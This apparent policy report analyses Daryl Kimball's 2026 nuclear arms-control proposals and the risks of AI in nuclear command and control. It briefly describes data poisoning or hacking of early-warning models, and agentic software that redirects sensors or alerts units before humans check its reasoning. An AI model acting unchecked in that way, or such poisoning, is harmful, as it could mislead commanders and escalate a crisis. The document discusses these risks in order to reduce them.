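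Kimball's objection to three-way talks comes partly from watching the first attempt. At a 2019 meeting of Non-Proliferation Treaty members in New York, the Chinese ambassador sent an official hurrying to find him, then questioned him about Trump's proposal. By 2020 Kimball had concluded that the administration mainly wanted to embarrass China. Its envoy, Marshall Billingslea, placed small Chinese flags, which Kimball says were the wrong ones, at the table for talks with Russia, and the Chinese never came. Russia insisted that if China was included, France and Britain should be too. Kimball dismissed the flags as a publicity stunt, but China could have attended and tested whether the offer was serious.

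Kimball would use the P5 meetings to supplement the two-way talks. The five governments have met this way since 2010, but infrequently and never with their heads of state. He suggests sending undersecretaries and deputy foreign ministers, and making the sessions longer and more frequent. He proposes that the five revive a 1973 US–Soviet agreement in which the two sides promised not to threaten each other or their allies with nuclear weapons and to consult urgently in a crisis. They could also agree on technical measures to show that none of them is secretly testing nuclear weapons. He doubts that they could negotiate weapons limits as easily, because they have such different numbers of weapons, types of forces and priorities.

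Two sets of talks would avoid China's objection to a three-way format and let Washington and Moscow start on the cuts Beijing demands. But they would need more negotiators than one set, and Kimball thinks the administration is incapable of even one sustained negotiation. It has shrunk the State Department and the National Security Council, and Rubio runs both. The plan also requires Moscow to negotiate. Kimball told Zubenko that the Kremlin had become willing to discuss nuclear weapons separately from Ukraine. But the Arms Control Association reported that in August a Russian official said the two governments were not in contact on arms control, and blamed US sanctions and US support for Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia.

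### A freeze on launchers

While these talks went on, Kimball wanted all five governments to freeze their forces. Kimball (2023) first proposed the freeze that April, in *Global Nuclear Freeze Could Avert New Arms Race*. By January 2026 he wanted it to cover strategic launchers instead of warheads. In July, in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) put the number of launchers at fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia and about 550 for China, including its unfilled silos. France and Britain had about 96 between them.

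Launchers are easier to count than warheads because most are large and hard to hide. A satellite can photograph a silo field, a bomber base or a submarine in port, so a government can check much of the total without anyone's permission. Satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile or a storage bunker. Counting those requires inspectors, and China has never let foreigners count its warheads. A launcher count would still be uncertain for missile trucks, some of which China keeps in mountain tunnels.

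The drawback of a launcher freeze is that it would still allow warheads to increase. China could fill every empty silo without breaking the freeze. The Federation of American Scientists assigns 150 warheads to the missiles for China's 320 desert silos. One warhead in each silo would raise the federation's estimate of China's whole arsenal from 620 to 790. If China could build enough warheads to put three on each missile, the total would be about 1,430, with no more launchers than today.

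The United States and Russia could do the same. New START's limits averaged about two warheads per deployed missile or bomber, and in 2023 Kimball estimated that each country could deploy 3,000 or more warheads by loading more. A freeze would rule out some American plans, such as reopening the four closed missile tubes on each Trident submarine. But it would allow the quickest way to add several hundred warheads, which is to put them on missiles already in service.

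Kimball argues that a freeze at these levels would not weaken any country's ability to deter an attack. It might suit Beijing better than his 2023 version because China, which has about a sixth as many warheads as the United States but more than two-thirds as many launchers, could finish arming the silos it has built. For the same reason, American critics could say that the freeze would legitimize the buildup that alarms them. In December Kimball partly limited such a buildup by adding a pledge not to put more warheads on existing delivery systems, but that pledge would be much harder to verify without inspections.

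### Contacts from February to August 2026

In his interview with Zubenko, Kimball said that the administration had made no formal proposal to China for nuclear arms control talks. PIR Center published the interview on 31 March, but Kimball made the statement between early February and March, since he referred to DiNanno's speech of 6 February and spoke of possible March meetings in Geneva as still ahead. In March DiNanno told a Senate committee that "our engagement with the P5 is ongoing" but gave no details.

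On 29 April Yeaw told the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in New York that Washington had given Russia, China and the P5 "detailed proposals" on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing earlier in the year. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed. Yeaw and Kimball could both be right if American officials made their proposals after the interview, or made them orally to all five governments without offering China separate talks. In July Kimball still called the American offer vague. He warned that a five-sided negotiation could become a "formula for further inaction" if it replaced two-way talks.

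The review conference, which treaty members hold to assess progress and agree on further steps, ran from 27 April to 22 May and ended without consensus for the third consecutive time. The American delegation focused on China's buildup, but Kimball blamed all five nuclear powers for the weakness of the final draft. They had insisted on removing passages that committed them to begin disarmament negotiations or even to pursue discussions urgently. The remaining text called for "constructive dialogue" and noted that this "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

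Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May, while the conference was under way. On the flight home he said he had raised denuclearization with Xi Jinping and received "a very positive response", though he did not want to say anybody had committed. Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control in his account. He said the presidents had agreed on a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the White House repeated much of the phrase two days later. Since Beijing uses "strategic stability" to describe the whole relationship, the phrase did not confirm Trump's claim.

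Trump also said he was holding back a $12 billion to $14 billion arms package for Taiwan as "a very good negotiating chip". Beijing had cited arms sales to Taiwan as its reason for suspending nuclear talks in 2024. The delay did not bring China back to formal talks.

On 6 July China fired a submarine-launched missile eastward over the Pacific. It notified countries in the region, but several complained that the notice had come too late. On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries issued a joint statement asking governments to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches, including the type of missile, launch area, direction and expected time. The statement did not name China. The Hague Code, a voluntary agreement on missile launches with 145 members, sets no minimum notice period. Kimball had suggested launch notices in 2023 as one of the easiest places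 to start. The dispute was about timing and detail rather than whether to give notice, so it should be among the easier ones to settle.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Xi visited the White House on 24 September. According to Kimball's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the White House said that Trump had "advocated for trilateral arms control negotiations", but the Chinese account did not mention them. Beijing has instead proposed that nuclear-armed states negotiate a no-first-use agreement, which would restrict when governments may use nuclear weapons but would not stop China from building more.

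Mid-level American and Chinese officials had been meeting quietly on the sidelines of P5 sessions. US officials said the talks covered China's force levels and an American allegation, which China denies, that it carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests detected two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test but could not establish their cause. The meetings were close to the two-way talks alongside the P5 that Kimball preferred, but he wanted them to be more regular and to involve more senior officials.

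The P5 met again in New York in the week of 5 October, with France as chair. None of the five governments has said publicly what they discussed. CNN reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied this on 9 October, as Kimball reported in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). On 8 October, Yeaw had repeated the testing allegation at a public event in New York, in a presentation that several diplomats called "confrontational".

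On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but they set no date for it and accepted no limits on their arsenals. In *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) quote Kimball as saying, "We need much more than rhetoric."

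Kimball called the declaration "useful but woefully insufficient" in his December editorial for the Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The P5 had issued the same warning about nuclear war in 2022, with a stronger commitment to disarmament, and already had a dialogue on nuclear matters. He wrote that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China in any format. Even so, Xi went further than Kimball had expected early in the year, when he told Zubenko that China would not agree to three-way talks. Xi has since agreed to a three-way dialogue, although not to negotiations on weapons.

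Xi's published statement also omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It is too early to treat this as a change of policy, because on the morning of the summit Trump told Fox News that the Chinese were willing to stop building but wanted to know whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return. Trump called this "a hard thing to do". A cut of that size would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times China's estimated total.

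## AI in nuclear weapons systems and the US–China summits of 2026

Kimball also wants rules for the software that helps governments decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He made this case most fully in a speech on 14 July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the popes' summer retreat near Rome. He was speaking to an assembly of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear weapons experts and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On 16 July the assembly issued the Rome Declaration, which calls for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, said the declaration's practical value depends on governments turning its principles into rules. Kimball proposed some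 rules in his speech and added to them in a September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

### How AI could lead to nuclear war

AI can sort through sensor data much faster than human analysts, but Kimball expects armed forces to speed up their operations instead of giving leaders more time to think. A leader might then have only minutes to choose from a list of military responses that an algorithm had drawn up. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, would make it harder to reject all the options, especially under stress. Kimball notes that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

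AI could also make it easier to find hidden weapons. Ballistic missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles can survive a first strike because an enemy does not know where they all are. If an enemy could use AI to track them continuously, their owner would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, or to build more weapons in peacetime. Better American sensors have already made China's weapons harder to hide, so Beijing is likely to take this danger seriously.

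An adversary could also tamper with the data a model learns from (data poisoning) or break into its network during a crisis. Either could cause the model to miss a real attack or report a false one. The Pentagon's plan to connect its nuclear and conventional command systems adds to the risk. A cyberattack meant to disrupt conventional forces could look like an attempt to disable nuclear ones, and a software error on the conventional side could spread to the nuclear side.

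In his editorial, Kimball also warned that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He wrote that India "launched such an attack" during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, but does not say that they hit nuclear sites or that AI helped choose the targets. Kimball gave no source, so the claim is weak evidence for his warning.

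A hypothetical crisis illustrates how several of these dangers could combine. China blockades Taiwan, and the United States sends bombers and submarines to the western Pacific. American software starts tracking China's missile trucks. Chinese commanders notice the extra surveillance, fear they are about to lose the trucks, and order crews to load warheads from storage. The American software was trained on years of Chinese exercises but never on a real crisis. It reports with high confidence that China is preparing to launch.

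American hackers then disable a network that directs China's conventional missiles. The network also carries orders to nuclear units, so Beijing concludes that Washington is attacking its nuclear command. Minutes later, Chinese early-warning software misreads incomplete data and reports incoming missiles. China's leader has ten minutes to choose from a list of five responses, none of which is to wait, and orders the first.

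### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Chinese and American officials approved every step in that story, and a person gave the final order. This is why Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". It rules out letting a machine launch weapons on its own, but a person could still start a war by trusting a machine's output.

He adds in the editorial that governments have not agreed on a definition of the principle and have no way to hold each other to it. Their existing promises also vary in scope. In its report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, the United States went beyond the Lima statement by promising a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. A strict reading of "informing" would require a person to check the evidence of an attack as well as give the order, but under a looser reading an officer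 would only need to pass on the software's conclusion.

Wider diplomatic efforts have not settled the matter. The United States included similar language in its 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI, but the published version did not mention nuclear weapons. International summits on responsible military AI in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña covered so many subjects that Kimball thinks they could do little about nuclear systems. They also lacked American, Russian and Chinese support. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that AI in NC3 will stay under human control and will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution comes closest to what Kimball wants, but it is not binding.

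### Firebreaks and Kimball's other remedies

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to commit to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and to build "firebreaks" into their command systems. A firebreak is an automatic barrier that stops any step towards nuclear use unless a person approves it. For example, AI that helps detect an attack would have no physical connection to the system that sends launch orders. A person would have to read the warning on one system and act on another, so an error or a hacker could not pass straight from the warning system to the launch system.

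He would also ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, whether in peacetime war plans or during a war. Governments would regularly report how they use AI in nuclear command to a standing group of experts from many countries. In September he also proposed independent audits. The table gives an assessment of how far the United States and China could carry out each measure without other countries, and whether each could check that the other was complying.

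| Measure | Could the two governments agree on it alone? | Could each check the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment to human control | Yes, though Kimball wants all nuclear-armed states to join | No. A launch order looks the same from outside however its sender reached the decision |
| Firebreaks | Yes | Only with access to secret command systems |
| No AI selection of nuclear targets | Yes | No. War plans are secret, and software leaves no visible trace |
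| Reports to an expert body | They could exchange reports, but the body would need other members | Each could see that a report had arrived, but not whether it was complete |
| Independent audits | Yes, if each appointed its own auditors | Only as far as it trusted the other's auditors |

Satellites cannot verify any of these measures, though they could largely verify a freeze on launchers. Inspectors would not solve the problem either, because to prove that a firebreak works, a government would have to show a rival the design of its nuclear command system, including any weak points. It could also change the software after the inspectors left.

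A firebreak would be worth having even without verification, because each government has its own reasons to prevent an accidental launch. But it would not have stopped the invented crisis above, in which a person approved the launch. Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would help more in such a crisis because leaders could wait to find out whether an alarm is real. China, however, appears to be moving towards launch on warning.

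### The military case for AI

American commanders argue that AI will strengthen deterrence. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that advanced AI and data analysis would "provide decision advantage", the ability to understand events and respond faster than an enemy. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps staff interpret large amounts of data. A commander who understands what an enemy is doing has less reason to assume the worst. Good warning software might have shown that the Chinese crews in the invented crisis were protecting their trucks.

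Cotton also promised in 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, takes a similar position in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026). He wants the Pentagon to use AI, including language models, to understand how a conflict might escalate, while people keep control of launch decisions. Kimball would presumably accept some of these uses in planning and training, but he objects to using the same tools to suggest nuclear targets.

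Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gives a more detailed account than either side. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he lists early warning and the verification of arms control agreements among the areas where AI could make nuclear war less likely. He also sees clear value and little risk in using AI to design warheads and keep them safe. But he thinks the danger of speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing human involvement outweighs the benefits. The summary of Peters's article quotes this judgement but omits the words about speeding up decisions, the point on which the commanders and Kimball disagree most.

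Shanahan worries less about launch systems than about what feeds into them. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, which draw on many other sensors and networks. A small error in one model could spread through several others before it reached a commander. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports, and the president's advisers might never learn that AI had shaped their briefing. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would be easier to carry out than most of Kimball's proposals, since the US government could order it without China's agreement.

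He also wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. A month later SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) described a "rapid integration" of AI into nuclear and related weapon systems, but this is a wider group than NC3, so the two statements are compatible. Kimball's claim in 2026 that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing" to add AI to nuclear command is harder to confirm. Correll's statement gives it some support, but Strategic Command does much more than run NC3, and analysts told War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Secrecy makes it hard to know who is right, particularly about China and Russia.

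### What better models would change

Some of the dangers Kimball describes should shrink as AI improves. In his July speech he quoted Shanahan's view that language models are "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for nuclear intelligence work. Shanahan wrote that ten months before the speech, and models have become much more capable since. They should make fewer obvious mistakes and may become better at detecting tampering with their data.

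Even a very reliable warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a system raises one false alarm a year, never misses a real attack, and the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year. About 999 in every 1,000 alarms would then be false. If a better model cut false alarms to one every ten years, about 99 in 100 would still be false. Officers who had seen only one false alarm in a decade would be more inclined to believe the next alarm, so automation bias could grow as the software improved.

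Submarine tracking also becomes more dangerous as it becomes more reliable, because a very good tracker might threaten a country's nuclear deterrent. Researchers interviewed by 80,000 Hours argue that if AI undermined nuclear deterrence, it could give one country an unrivalled ability to coerce the others. A pledge of human control would not prevent this, because a person could fully control a first strike that AI had made possible. Mixed command systems would remain dangerous no matter how good the models were, because the risk comes from the shared network.

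Shanahan has also grown more worried since 2025. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), a speech in Washington on 11 September, he said that developments over the past year had made the risks worse. He now especially emphasizes software that acts on people's behalf. A person has time to notice if a model only misreads a satellite image, but a model that also redirects sensors or alerts other units may change the situation before anyone has checked its reasoning.

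### The Washington summit

In his September editorial, Kimball asked Trump and Xi to use their meeting that month to start high-level talks on nuclear risk reduction and on "rules of the road" for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Shanahan also hoped the meeting would begin to turn the Lima principle into practical measures.

The two presidents reached a more general agreement on AI. The White House announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It also said that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. A report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Urgent* (2026), confirms the dialogue, the November date and the channel, but calls the technology "artificial intelligence"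 throughout. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the Chinese government's account of the meeting adds that "AI must be kept under human control". None of these announcements about AI mentions nuclear weapons.

An incident channel could be useful in a nuclear crisis. In the hypothetical case, an American message that the cyberattack was aimed only at conventional missiles might have made Beijing pause, if Beijing believed it. But Berkowitz reports that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, prepared the agreement, and neither runs nuclear forces. The channel would need a direct link to military commanders to be much help in the ten minutes after an alarm.

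Lonergan regards these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidents. She thinks critics should not judge them as arms control, since they limit nothing and have no enforcement or verification. As a confidence-building measure, the September agreement was a reasonable start, but it did not include the nuclear talks Kimball wanted.

### The Shenzhen understanding

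Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first statement would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might let that drone act alone. Bessent did not say which version the presidents had agreed on or what would count as human involvement.

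China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes no agreement on military AI. It reports that Xi said the two countries "should" work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi's proposal is broader than Bessent's version because it covers civilian AI, but it is not a joint commitment.

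The Shenzhen understanding could still matter because, if Bessent described it correctly, it goes beyond the Lima statement by covering conventional forces, whose mistakes could start a nuclear war. But both governments published the Lima sentence, so each can quote it back to the other. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting contains nothing Washington could quote to Beijing in support of Bessent's version. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by late November how the understanding would work.

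Kimball's December editorial for the Arms Control Association focused on the nuclear declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin made in Shenzhen. In the group's August newsletter, he had called the human-in-the-loop principle "woefully insufficient", so the vague understanding Bessent described would probably not satisfy him either.

### Is AI easier to negotiate than arsenals?

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AI in nuclear systems may be easier to agree on than nuclear weapons themselves. Governments have found it fairly easy to reject letting an algorithm launch a nuclear weapon. Perry World House argues that an agreement could remain relevant for years because armed forces adopt AI slowly, in response to the usual objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy. It also notes that AI companies already publish some of their standards and testing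 practices, which negotiators could refer to without asking for military secrets.

The record since 2024 supports part of this view. Xi accepted the Lima statement while China was refusing to discuss its arsenal, and in September 2026 he agreed to a dialogue on AI but not to negotiations on warheads. But these agreements were easy partly because neither government had to change its forces or plans. Rules on target selection or missile tracking would be far more demanding and would involve the same fears of a first strike that have blocked talks on arsenals.

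NIPP, an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that AI is poorly suited to treaty limits because it is a general-purpose technology that inspectors can't count as they count missiles. The institute also suspects that China, which is behind in advanced models and chips, would benefit from slowing everyone else down. These are good objections to a treaty limiting AI as a whole, but they have less force against a firebreak, which would restrict what a few military systems may do and leave the AI industry alone.

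The lack of trust is a bigger obstacle to Kimball's programme. The White House and Xinhua used different names for the technology the two governments had agreed to discuss, and neither government can examine the other's command system. As a modest first step, the governments could require each other to use the incident channel to report any malfunction in early-warning software and any cyberattack that might have reached nuclear command by mistake. This would require no inspections, and it would show whether either government was willing to admit a dangerous mistake to the other.
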